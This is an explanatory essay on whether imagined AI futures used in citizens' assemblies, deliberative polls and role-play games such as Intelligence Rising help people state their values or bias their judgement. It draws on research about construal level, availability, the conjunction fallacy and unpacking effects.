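# Speculative AI futures in public deliberation: do imagined scenarios bring out people's values or distort them?

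## How the public is asked to deliberate about AI that does not yet exist

In public deliberation on future AI, ordinary people learn about, discuss and judge AI systems that nobody has built yet. Governments, companies and research groups run these exercises. Since there is no working system to inspect, the organisers usually supply a substitute, such as a short story set in 2035, a mock-up of a device, or a game in which the players run a country or a technology company. These substitutes are called scenarios. Each describes one possible future and is meant to help people think, not to predict what will happen.

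Interest in the practice has grown along with AI. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* recounts how Meta brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to consider how AI chatbots should develop. After interviews and workshops in mid-2024, Tim Davies set out options for doing something similar worldwide in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*. In September 2026, Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang proposed a citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. It would represent humanity, be independent of AI companies and national governments, and help set the speed at which the most powerful systems advance. Its members would spend much of their time on advanced AI, meaning AI markedly more capable or more autonomous than anything in use when they meet.

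### Mini-publics

Meta's forum and the assembly that Landemore and Tang propose are both mini-publics. A mini-public is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot to mirror a population, who learn about an issue and discuss it before giving a judgement. It combines sortition and deliberation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* defines sortition as random selection of a representative group of citizens, and deliberation as reasoned debate among citizens on matters of common concern.

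Organisers choose members by lot because an open invitation mostly attracts people who already care about the subject. In a common version, they post 10,000 to 20,000 letters to a random sample of the population. They then draw a second lot among those who accept, adjusted so that the final group matches the wider population on demographic traits. The members read briefings and question witnesses, who may be scientists, interest groups or people the issue affects. Afterwards they discuss the issue, mostly in small groups, usually with a trained facilitator who tries to stop the most confident members from taking over.

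The output depends on the form of deliberation. A citizens' assembly, typically 40 to 150 people over several days, writes recommendations together and votes on them, often adding a minority report for views that lost the vote. A citizens' jury is smaller, typically 12 to 25 people, and hears witnesses to answer a set question. In 2018, for example, a jury in the Forest of Dean in England chose between possible locations for a hospital. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they read briefings, talk in small groups and question experts, but they don't write a joint text.

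In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Ieva Česnulaitytė worked out how large these exercises have been and how long they have lasted. The figures come from 289 cases that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, had gathered by 2020.

| Form | Average number of people | Average days of meetings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | Detailed joint recommendations |
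| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 | 4.1 | Joint recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | Individual survey answers, and how they changed |

The average for juries is higher than the usual definition suggests because Česnulaitytė includes the larger panels common in Canada and Australia, which have around 36 to 45 members. The assembly row is based on only six cases. Česnulaitytė also moved five bodies that had called themselves citizens' assemblies into the jury category because their design fitted it better. A "citizens' assembly on AI" may therefore be thirty people meeting over a few days or a hundred people meeting over most of a year.

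Participants who find a scenario odd or slanted can do more about it in some formats than in others. Assembly members can often ask for more information or different witnesses. A deliberative poll has to ask the same questions before and after deliberation, and Česnulaitytė describes its design as rigid, with no room for participants to influence the process. If the scenario in the briefing leaves something out, a participant can object in the small group, but the final survey stays the same.

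James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* presents the resulting changes in opinion as the conclusions the public would reach if people had the opportunity to become more informed and engaged. How far that holds depends on what information is available about the subject. In a 2011 deliberative poll in South Korea on unification with the North, the share of participants who agreed that unification would benefit the South rose from 48 to 73 per cent over the event. The briefing could give them facts about the two Koreas, but anything about a united Korea, which did not exist, was a projection.

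In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology developed the consensus conference, in which about 16 lay citizens question a panel of experts over four days and then try to agree on recommendations. A 1999 consensus conference on gene technology in food recommended an office to oversee the labelling of genetically modified products. Its experts could describe products that companies were already making. Experts on advanced AI can explain how today's models work and where they fail, but like the citizens, they can only forecast what future models will do.

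### Scenarios and participatory foresight

Military planners began to use scenarios in the 1950s, and policy analysts and companies later adopted them. In the version of this practice called participatory foresight, non-experts explore, write or act out possible futures in structured exercises.

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by what the user needs to know. Some predict what will happen. Exploratory scenarios describe what can happen, starting from the present and following its trends and uncertainties, usually to several different endings. Normative scenarios show how to reach a target. The group first describes the future it wants. According to a summary that Aalto University gives its students, the group then works backward from that future, staying within what is possible. Futures researchers call this backcasting.

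Exploratory scenarios may carry values, as normative ones do. Van Notten and colleagues (2003) classify scenarios by whether they include norms and, separately, by whether they work forward from today or backward from a goal. They add that hybrids are common in practice. For example, a story about what *could* happen with AI tutors, in which the child ends up with excellent marks and no friends, is exploratory in form, but it is fairly plain what the reader is meant to worry about.

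Two further kinds are design fiction and role-play. Design fiction presents an object or story as if it came from the future. One research team built a prototype stick for sharing smells, much as people share photographs by phone, and used it to get people talking about what such a technology might be for. In role-play, participants act out parts. Another team ran a *Dungeons & Dragons*-style game with journalists to learn how they saw a possible tool for detecting deepfakes (fake images or recordings made with AI).

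Both examples come from the fullest survey of the field so far, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*. They searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, for papers from January 2015 to January 2025 that used scenarios to think about emerging technologies. Of 555 records, 59 qualified. The yearly number rose from about two before 2021 to 15 in 2024, and AI was the main subject of 21 papers, all but one from 2022 or later. The papers' terms were inconsistent. Of the 59, 33 mainly used "speculative design", a broad term that covers much of design fiction, and 19 used "scenario-based" methods. The main text gives no separate totals for exploratory, normative and role-play scenarios, so there is no reliable figure for how common each one is.

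In 22 papers, the largest group, computing researchers said they used scenarios to learn about the needs and values of the people a technology would affect. Twelve papers aimed to help marginalised groups imagine futures of their own, ten to provoke ethical reflection, ten to anticipate threats, and five to explore how people see a novel technology.

Barnett and colleagues also graded how much power the participants had. In 21 papers the researchers only consulted them, for example by asking them to rank or comment on ready-made options. In 17 the participants helped to create the scenarios or designs, though without equal authority, and in only five they owned the process. Barnett and colleagues note that the aim of gathering values tended to go with consultation, the lowest level, and experts alone wrote the scenarios in 19 of the 21 papers at that level. So the researchers most interested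 in what lay people value have tended to ask them to react to a future that someone else wrote. In two of the 59 papers, a language model wrote the scenarios. Barnett and colleagues favour scenarios as a way of including the public, but they quote an earlier futures scholar, Cynthia Selin, who wrote that scenarios are "always selective and political".

It is much harder to learn from this literature whether the scenarios changed anyone's mind. Under "evaluation", the review codes who judged the scenarios, how many people did so and what expertise they had. It lists no variable for effects on participants' opinions. A paper can therefore count as having an evaluation without comparing people who read the scenario with people who did not.

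### A role-play example: Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is the best-documented role-play about advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works and reports on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. In the basic design, two teams play states and two play multinational technology companies. Each turn, a team picks up to two policy actions, worded as it likes, and decides where to put its AI research effort on a "technology tree" that shows which advances depend on which. The top of the tree is AI that would transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. Teams commit without seeing each other's moves and may keep some of their own secret. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once and narrates the result, taking account of each team's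 budget and its "hard", "soft" and "cyber" power. The game sets conditions under which a team wins and others under which everybody loses.

The players were far from representative of the public. In at least 10 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to. At least 39 games included someone with expert knowledge. The groups that booked sessions were mostly university courses, think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, student groups, training courses and AI companies; government was not a listed category. Another five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to already know and worry about AI risk.

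The facilitators' reported lessons illustrate a difficulty with scenarios generally. They report that in most games the companies' progress outran the governments' ability to plan for it, but they also explain that they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. Players could in principle have broken this pattern, and it may well hold in the real world, but its recurrence across games is weak evidence that it does, because the rules encourage it. The facilitators helped to write the game, and they acknowledge pushing its stories in particular directions, "both explicitly and implicitly".

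The game also has two purposes: to explore plausible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Raising awareness is a good aim for a teaching exercise, but an awkward one for an exercise meant to find out what people think, because the designers hope players will leave more worried than before. The 2025 paper reports the facilitators' reflections and leaves the question of how much players' views change to a separate publication.

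### Values, forecasts and policy choices

An exercise about future AI may collect people's values, forecasts and policy choices. Values are what matters to people and how they trade one good against another. Forecasts are what they expect to happen. Policy choices are what they think somebody should do about it, and normally depend on both a value and a forecast. Much of the argument over scenarios comes from confusing the three.

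Suppose a citizens' jury reads a story set in 2035 in which an AI system decides which patients get an intensive-care bed. It turns down an elderly man, and nobody at the hospital can tell his daughter why. The organisers ask whether hospitals should let AI make such decisions, and the jury says no. One member says no because she thinks a human should answer for life-and-death decisions, however good the machine is. Another expects the system to make mistakes, and would change his mind if it proved more accurate than doctors. A third objects only to the missing explanation, and would accept the system if the hospital had to give reasons. The organisers then report that the public wants AI kept out of intensive care.

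That report merges one juror's value, another's forecast and a third's conditional yes into a single policy choice. The first juror would probably endorse that choice, the second would endorse it only as long as his forecast held, and the third never made it. A newspaper could make the opposite mistake by treating the jury's alarm at the story as evidence that such systems are likely to arrive, though the jurors had no special knowledge of how likely that was.

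Some writers conclude that a mini-public should concentrate on what it does best. The 2026 essay *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* considers assemblies exceptionally well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept for the sake of those values, which does not ordinarily require them to diagnose an urgent technical incident. This division is sensible, but it does not settle what happens when people express their values in response to a story, because the story has a forecast built into it. The writer of the intensive-care scenario chose a machine that gives no reasons. If the daughter had received a clear letter of explanation, the third juror might have voted yes while holding the same values.

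The dispute is over whether a vivid scenario set far in the future helps people say what they value or supplies the answer for them. A vivid scenario is told with concrete detail, characters, images or personal relevance, rather than as a plain summary of the same content. On the first reading, the daughter in the corridor helped the third juror discover that she cared a great deal about "transparency in automated decision-making", a phrase she might have shrugged at in a survey. On the second reading, the writer prompted the demand for explanations by putting an unexplained refusal into the story. Psychologists use the term "constructed preference" for a preference that people form while answering a question, and which therefore depends on how the question is asked.

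A transcript of the jury's discussion can't show whether the scenario brought out the jurors' values or distorted them. To find out, researchers have to vary the scenario, or leave it out for some participants, and see whether the answers change and whether the change lasts. Few studies have done this with long-range AI scenarios in a deliberating group. Most of the relevant evidence comes from other topics, or from individuals reading alone.

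## The case that imagined futures bring out people's values

Defenders of imagined futures argue that people judging an AI system nobody has built will say more of what they care about if they are given a concrete scenario than if they are only asked a question. They rarely claim that the scenario shows what AI will do. Five arguments support their view, and because these come from different fields, one could fail without weakening the others.

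### Waiting for experience means deliberating too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, argued that while a technology is young, people can still change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, companies have invested, other systems depend on the technology, and change has become slow and expensive. Policy scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples was an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which took the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads to be their most serious problem. The commission could see and deal with dust, but the larger effects of mass motoring became clear only once people had rearranged their lives around it.

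If a citizens' jury on AI tutors waits until people have experience with them, it will meet after schools have signed contracts, teachers have dropped the lessons that the tutors replaced, and thousands of children have grown used to the tutors. A jury that meets earlier has only today's products and someone's account of where they may lead. A scenario is such an account, in a form that non-specialists can argue with. Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011), in *Assessing Expectations*, note that several writers had by then called for judging technologies while they are still emerging. The assembly that Landemore and Tang propose depends on similar reasoning, because people can set the pace of a system only before it arrives.

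But a scenario addresses only half of the dilemma. It lets people discuss a technology's effects earlier, but it doesn't tell them what those effects will be. A novelist hired by the royal commission might well have written about dust. Lucivero and colleagues warn that early assessments usually start from promises, expectations and visions, whose plausibility ethicists should not take for granted. Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting, and instead recommended choices whose errors people could recognise and reverse at low cost. A jury that followed his advice would spend less time discussing life in 2035 and more time discussing contract lengths, off switches and who can order a withdrawal.

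The timing argument would look much weaker if juries that met after a technology had spread changed policy about as often as juries that met before. Researchers could also compare the recommendations of past exercises with the technologies that eventually arrived. If citizens had mostly debated technologies that never arrived, that would count against the argument too, because meeting early would have gained them little.

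### People need something concrete to form a view on

Timing explains why people should deliberate early, but not why they need a story to do it. The argument for using a story comes from research on value elicitation, the study of how to find out what people's values are. In a 1991 paper titled "Value elicitation: is there anything in there?", the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff answered that it depends on what you ask about.

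Fischhoff described a spectrum of assumptions that researchers make about people's values. At one end, researchers assume that people have articulated values, meaning they already know what they want on any question and the researcher only has to ask clearly. Much opinion polling relies on this assumption. At the other end, researchers assume that people have only basic values. On this view, people hold settled views only on familiar matters, where they have had the chance to try things, make mistakes and think again. For everything else, they have a few general commitments and must work out what those imply when asked. In between, researchers assume that people have what Fischhoff called partial perspectives, which are stable views of moderate complexity that help them start on a hard question but don't settle it.

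He also listed conditions under which people are likely to have articulated values. These include personal familiarity, public discussion, consequences that are few, certain and already experienced, and a single social role from which to answer. A question about someone's own commute meets most of these conditions, but a question about whether an AI system should run a hospital ward at night meets almost none. Nobody has lived through such an arrangement, its effects are many and uncertain, and the same person may have to answer as a patient, a taxpayer and a nurse's husband.

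Laboratory evidence suggests that people form many of their preferences while answering questions about them. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes two decades of studies in which ways of asking that should be equivalent produced systematically different answers. In the classic example, people consider two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, even though both answers are meant to show which bet they prefer. If preferences between simple bets depend this much on how the question is asked, it would be surprising if preferences about advanced AI were more stable.

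Defenders of scenarios conclude from this that a plain survey question only appears neutral. Fischhoff thought researchers could make two mistakes. If they treat unformed values as finished ones, they get answers that mean little and reflect the single perspective the question happened to take. If they offer new perspectives to people who have already made up their minds, they may shake a justified confidence. The first mistake is more likely on an unfamiliar topic, so researchers ought to help people by presenting several considerations, letting them notice where their answers conflict, and allowing them to revise.

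Research on environmental values gives another reason to use stories to help people express their values. Economists often ask how much people would pay to protect a wetland or a forest. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic) lists criticisms of these surveys, including that they omit important information and that the context sways the results. *In Search of Value Literacy* (Satterfield, 2001) argues that emotionally neutral questions and answers are particularly ill-suited to ethical thoughts, and discusses narrated and more emotional alternatives. Someone who can't put a price on a river, or rate its importance out of ten, may still be able to say exactly what is wrong in a story about losing it.

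People do seem willing to work at forming their values. *Eliciting public values for complex policy decisions* describes two "public value forums" in which members of the West German public considered long-term energy policy. Organisers combined the participants' values with experts' factual assessments in a formal model, then compared the result with the participants' intuitive judgements. The paper reports that the two conflicted substantially, and that participants felt comfortable with the procedure and were eager to resolve the inconsistencies. This evidence comes from a real, long-term policy question, and it supports helping people to form their values. But the participants were helped by structured scoring, so the study doesn't show whether a vivid story is a good way to do this.

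A fair test would give two groups different but equally well-made stories about the same AI system. If the stories help people apply values they already hold, the two groups should move closer together as they think and talk, and each person's final judgement should be related to what they said mattered to them beforehand. If each group keeps the values its own story stressed, the writers supplied those values. The argument would also fail, though less badly, if people who read a plain summary formed judgements just as stable and as well connected to their other beliefs.

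### Distance gives general values more weight

Construal level theory gives a reason to see the remoteness of advanced AI, so far treated as a handicap, as an advantage. The theory holds that people think more abstractly about events at a greater psychological distance, meaning events that feel further removed from them in time, place, social ties or likelihood. For example, people may think of a friend's wedding next year as a celebration of two people's love, but the day before it they think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

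Values are abstract too, so Trope and Liberman, the psychologists who developed the theory, reasoned that values should guide people's plans for distant events more than their plans for near ones. *When values matter* (Eyal, Sagristano and colleagues, 2009) reports four experiments that tested this. In one, participants rated the importance of values such as power, benevolence and hedonism on a standard questionnaire. They then said how likely they were to do each of 30 things, such as resting as much as they could, in either the near or the distant future. The importance of a value correlated more strongly with intentions to do the things that matched it when the future was distant. In another experiment, about volunteering, people's benevolence predicted how many hours they offered for the distant future, and the convenience of the timing did not. The reverse was true for the near future.

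Trope and Liberman describe a related study in which participants read about a policy to deport more illegal immigrants, starting either next week or next year. Participants learned whether the person they were about to discuss it with was for or against it, then said privately how they would vote. They shifted towards their partner's opinion when the policy was a week away, but not when it was a year away. Their votes on the more distant policy followed their own ideology more closely.

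These findings all come from individuals answering on their own, and none concern AI. Mini-publics might still benefit from imagined futures, because a question about 2045 could make participants less swayed by their own convenience and by the opinions of the people sitting next to them. Exercises that ask participants to speak for future generations add social distance to distance in time.

The reasoning also depends on two links, and both have been called into question. The first is that psychological distance makes people think more abstractly. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested this with 11,775 people in 78 laboratories. Participants chose between abstract and concrete descriptions of everyday actions, such as "securing the house" or "putting a key in the lock" for locking a door. The table gives the effects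 in standard deviations (SDs), the difference between the groups' averages divided by the spread of the answers. A positive number favours the theory.

| Kind of distance | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Time (tomorrow or next year) | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Place | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | No single original | 0.03 |
| Social ties | No single original | −0.27 |

The odd result for social ties arose because the abstract descriptions tended to sound more flattering, and people described those close to them in flattering terms. When Calderon and colleagues corrected for this, the effect vanished. A small effect remained for time. On a list of 19 actions, people thinking about next year chose an average of about 0.3 more abstract descriptions than people thinking about tomorrow.

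Supporters of the theory dispute the replication. The commentary *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* objects that it included many inattentive participants, non-native speakers and faulty translations, and presents a reanalysis and a new study that both show an effect of time. Inattention can't be the whole explanation, since dropping the 17 per cent of participants who failed a comprehension check barely changed the estimates. Independent support for some effect comes from *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, in which Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood had 485 students spend a minute imagining their lives either a day or a year ahead, and fixed their analysis in advance. Those who imagined the later date chose 13.9 abstract descriptions out of 25 on average, against 12.6 for the others, a difference of 0.28 SDs. In *Association between abstraction level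 and time*, Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup (2023) found that people associate the future with abstract words but largely don't associate the past with them, which is another difficulty for the theory because the past is distant too.

Putting an event a year away probably makes people think of it a little more abstractly, but the effect is much smaller than the early work suggested. Both of the large studies compared tomorrow with next year, so they didn't test whether putting an event twenty years away would have a larger effect.

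The evidence for the second link, from abstraction to values, is mixed. An earlier experiment by Eyal and others found that people judged immoral acts more harshly when they imagined them at a distance. Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, found the opposite in four experiments, with moral judgements becoming more extreme when people thought concretely. Žeželj and Jokić repeated the earlier experiments in 2014 and found no systematic effect of distance in time, according to *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. None of this work repeated the 2009 experiments on values and intentions, which matter most here. Those results still stand, but the explanation for them has become much less secure.

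Even if the theory is right, it is unclear whether distant questions reveal what people really want. In the blog post *Beware Far Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people balance values and practicalities roughly correctly in everyday choices, and that there is no good reason for values to count for so much more in distant ones. He concludes that distance biases people towards values and away from practical constraints. In *Far Thoughts Fit Ideals*, he adds that the "values" in these studies are mostly ideals that people are proud to voice. A defender could reply that a citizens' assembly is supposed to collect publicly defensible ideals and can leave the practicalities to officials. That is reasonable, but it doesn't address two other possible problems with distance. Trope and Liberman report that people came up with more arguments for a new policy, and fewer against it, when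 it was further off. The theory also predicts that distance makes conflicts over values harder to resolve, which is a drawback in a group that has to write joint recommendations.

A more basic problem with using the theory to defend vivid scenarios is that detail makes things feel close. Trope and Liberman suggest that people may take the concreteness of their mental picture as a sign that the event is near. A story set in 2045 with a named nurse, a humming corridor and a frightened daughter may therefore undo the distance that its date creates, and a story based on the reader's own life should undo more of it. Taken at face value, the theory supports asking questions about distant events that include very little detail.

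In the *Day Preconstruction Method*, people write a vivid description of a single day in their lives, either now, three months from now, or at half their remaining life expectancy, which may be decades away. Karlstad University's *Imagine the future helps us live more in line with our values* (2026) reports that those who imagined the distant day felt closer to their future selves and afterwards lived more in line with their values. The experiments found no effect on choices about real money. Participants also wrote about their own futures, so the findings are only weak evidence of how a jury would respond to somebody else's story about AI.

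Researchers could test the distance argument with a simple experiment. They would measure participants' values, then ask some participants about an AI policy that starts next month and others about the same policy starting in 2045, described either plainly or vividly. If values predict answers no better for 2045, distance does not have the effect its defenders claim. If values predict answers better for 2045 only when the description is plain, distance helps bring out people's values, but vivid detail weakens that effect.

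### Technologies change the values that people judge them by

The arguments so far assume that people's values stay the same while technology changes. Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding (2010) consider this a mistake. In *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality*, they distinguish a technology's "hard" impacts, such as effects on health and safety, from its "soft" ones, such as changes in responsibilities, moral norms and people's sense of who they are. In their view, other methods of anticipating soft impacts ignored the way that morality itself changes.

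4TU, the federation of Dutch technical universities, describes three faults in ordinary scenarios. They are usually based on technologists' assessments, so they cover moral questions haphazardly. They imagine a society without disputes. The people in them hold the moral beliefs of the writer's own time, as if technology could not affect those beliefs. A 1950s story about life in 2000, with video telephones and housewives, has all three faults.

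The alternative Boenink and her co-authors proposed is now known as the technomoral scenario. Their own example was about medical nanotechnology and experiments on human beings. The method has three steps, which a hypothetical AI system can illustrate. The system reads an unconscious patient's old messages and medical records and predicts which treatment he would have chosen.

The writers begin by describing current moral norms, who upholds them and where they came from. For example, relatives now commonly speak for a patient who can't speak for himself, and doctors are expected to respect what he would have wanted. Not long ago, many doctors simply made the decision themselves. This history matters because it shows which norms have changed before.

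Next they introduce the technology and work out the controversies it would provoke, using arguments that recur in debates about new technologies. Some people would argue from consequences, saying that the system may guess a parent's wishes better than a distressed son would. Others would appeal to rights and say that a prediction is not consent. People would also dispute its fairness, because it would have less data on people who write few messages. And some would say that deciding for a dying parent, even badly, is part of being someone's child.

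The third step is to judge how these disputes might plausibly end, based on how similar disputes ended in the past. Perhaps hospitals settle on a compromise in which the system advises and the family decides. The writers then take that outcome as the new moral landscape and start again. After ten years, most families follow the advice, and a daughter who overrules it has to explain herself. Her relatives say that she put her own feelings before her father's wishes, although the same choice would have counted as devotion at the start of the scenario.

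Jurors who read this have to consider whether they would want their society to come to see the daughter that way, which is a harder question than whether they would accept the system. Some might find the change appalling, while others might decide that they first objected only because the idea was unfamiliar. Either way, they learn something about how firmly they hold a value, which they could not have learned from a story in which morals stayed fixed.

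The method depends on moral change being at least roughly foreseeable. The research project behind it, described in *Developing scenarios of moral controversies concerning new biomedical technologies*, adopted this as a hypothesis and planned to match a historical case with controlled speculation in each of three areas of medicine. But *Forging a fit between technology and morality* (2010), a study of the Dutch debate on organ transplants, found that bodily integrity and self-determination had proved so robust that they contributed to the shortage of donor organs. People reinterpreted more flexible parts of their morality instead. More cases like this would count heavily against the argument. If the central principles usually hold, a jury can safely judge future technology by present values, and the third step of a technomoral scenario is just the writer's guess. The older scenarios can also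 be checked directly, by comparing the controversies they describe with the ones that took place.

A further difficulty is what the jury should report. Even if values will change, its members can only state the ones they have now, though they may hold them a little more loosely after reading the story. An official who wanted to know what the public values may then get a less definite answer than before, though defenders would say it is a more honest one.

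### Several futures can expose a hidden assumption

A technomoral scenario follows one path, but advocates of futures literacy want people to try out several. Futures literacy is the ability to notice how one's picture of the future shapes what one sees and does in the present. The movement is associated above all with Riel Miller, who led this work at UNESCO. Miller argues that everyone uses such a picture, mostly without realising it, and that people can't examine an assumption they don't know they are making.

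A UNESCO-style "futures literacy laboratory" tries to bring out those assumptions in stages. Participants first describe the future they expect and the one they hope for. The facilitators then ask them to describe how life works in an unfamiliar future, chosen because it breaks with the first two, not because it is likely or attractive. Finally, the participants compare the futures and see what new questions they have.

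A group of parents discussing AI tutors might expect the tutors to raise exam results and hope that poorer children will benefit most. In both cases, the parents are assuming that school is for passing exams. Suppose they then have to describe an ordinary weekday in a world where no university or employer looks at marks. Somebody may ask why children there still go to school, and the parents might answer that children go for friends, meals and being known by an adult. They might not have mentioned meals if they had been asked directly what they valued about school.

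Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, makes a similar case to policymakers. A prediction presents the future as fixed and leaves little room to shape it, whereas a range of futures lets people see how present actions could lead to different outcomes. Using several futures also partly addresses the concern that one slanted story will determine people's answers. However, facilitators still choose which future is meant to surprise participants, and this choice may influence what they discover. In the parents' case, the facilitators chose a world without marks, and the parents discovered an assumption about marks.

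Researchers could test this argument by comparing a futures literacy laboratory with a group that spends the same number of hours in ordinary discussion. Judges who don't know which group is which would count the assumptions each one identifies. Equal counts would weaken the case for futures literacy. It would be weakened as much if the laboratory groups identified more assumptions, but only ones the facilitators had designed the exercise to reveal.

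## The case that vivid futures distort people's judgement

Critics of imagined futures can accept that people need help to form a view on AI that nobody has built. But they object that a story meant to draw out values also changes what readers expect to happen, often without their noticing, and that this expectation then influences the policies they recommend. Psychologists have found several ways this happens, and philosophers of technology also argue that imagined futures waste attention. Almost none of the experiments concern AI, and nearly all tested individuals answering alone.

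### Picturing an event makes it seem likelier

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment with 97 undergraduates shortly before the 1976 American presidential election. Some imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. The students who had imagined a Carter victory gave Carter the better chance, although they had learned nothing new about either candidate.

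Earlier researchers had found that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem more likely, and attributed this to the causal links people created while explaining. Carroll suspected that picturing the event might be enough. His explanation was the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. This usually works well, because common things come to mind easily. It misleads people when something else has made an event easy to picture, such as a story a facilitator read out an hour ago.

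In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter extended the finding to people's own lives. Participants who imagined either winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Wishful thinking can't explain this, because the effect held for the arrest too. The researchers also tried the method on homeowners who would soon be able to buy cable television. They described its benefits plainly to some and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying the same benefits. About 47 per cent of those asked to imagine this later subscribed, compared with about 20 per cent of the others.

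A citizens' jury that spends a morning imagining an ordinary day in 2045 is doing much the same thing, for longer and with more help. Critics would expect its members to leave thinking that future more likely, even if the organisers tell them that scenarios are not forecasts. They would also expect the bias to be uneven, because a robot uprising is much easier to picture than a slow slide in which courts, companies and ministries come to depend on systems that nobody can check. If ease of imagining drives the effect, a jury that tries to imagine both may overrate the likelihood of the uprising and underrate that of the slide.

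### Detail makes a story more convincing and less probable

Adding a detail to a prediction can never make it more probable. Every future in which an earthquake causes a deadly flood is also a future with a deadly flood, so a deadly flood is at least as likely as one caused by an earthquake. This is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people readily break it. Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most people ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", a mistake called the conjunction fallacy.

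In April 1982 they also asked 245 students to estimate the chances of various real-world events in 1983. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood. The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2 per cent for the flood and 3.1 per cent for the earthquake and flood together.

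People with professional experience showed the effect too. That July, 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul answered similar questions. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14 per cent. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete break at 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high.

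The forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group of forecasters saw only one statement, so nobody had a reason to read the diplomatic break as a break without an invasion. Their answers therefore can't come from the kind of misreading that some critics suspect in the Linda problem, where people may read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist".

It is harder to dismiss the possibility that the invasion reminded forecasters of a route to a diplomatic break that they would otherwise have overlooked. If so, the group that read the shorter statement may have guessed too low, and the added detail may have made the other group more accurate. The two averages are inconsistent, but the experiment can't show which was wrong. The same doubt applies to a jury, because a detailed story about AI may make jurors overestimate a remote danger or notice a real one that none of them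 had considered.

A causal link between the details seems to explain much of the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Fifty-eight per cent wrongly chose the second description. When the detail about age belonged to an unrelated man, only 29 per cent made the error. Good storytellers routinely supply causal links, because a plot is incoherent without them.

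Consider a scenario about AI tutors in which each step has an 80 per cent chance of following from the steps before it.

| Step in the story | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance that everything so far has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Most schools license an AI tutor | 80% | 80% |
| Schools cut teachers' hours to pay for it | 80% | 64% |
| Pupils spend most of the day with the tutor | 80% | 51% |
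| The tutor's maker sells pupils' records to employers | 80% | 41% |
| Employers stop asking for exam results | 80% | 33% |

A reader who finds every step plausible has accepted a story that is twice as likely to be false as true. If each step had a 60 per cent chance, which is still more likely than not, the whole story would have a chance of about 8 per cent. Yet the full story can be more convincing than any of its steps alone. "Employers will stop asking for exam results" sounds far-fetched until the reader learns that, in the story, employers can buy ten years of a pupil's records instead.

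The 33 per cent is the chance that the whole story happens. The ending could be much more likely, because employers might stop asking for exam results for other reasons, such as widespread cheating. A juror would also be wrong to dismiss the ending because the story is improbable.

Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke errors, so their percentages don't show how common such errors are in ordinary life. They also found that small changes in wording greatly reduced the errors. In a version of the heart attack problem that asked for percentages, 65 per cent of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. When the question asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25 per cent did. The error rate fell to 11 per cent among students who also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. An organiser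 could use this method by asking jurors to picture 100 possible versions of 2045 and say in how many of them each step of the story happens.

### Splitting the future into stories inflates the total

Organisers often try to be fair by presenting several scenarios, but this can cause a different error. If a list of futures covers every possibility and only one of them can happen, their probabilities must add up to one. People's estimates often add up to more, because each future seems more likely when described separately. Psychologists call this an unpacking effect.

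Suppose a juror thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI will make most medical decisions by 2045, and a 70 per cent chance that it won't. The organisers then split the first possibility into three stories, in which the main cause is hospitals cutting costs, patients demanding it, or insurers insisting on it. She finds each story believable and gives each 20 per cent. Her estimate for AI making most medical decisions has doubled to 60 per cent, though she has learned no new facts about medicine or AI, and her probabilities now add up to 130 per cent.

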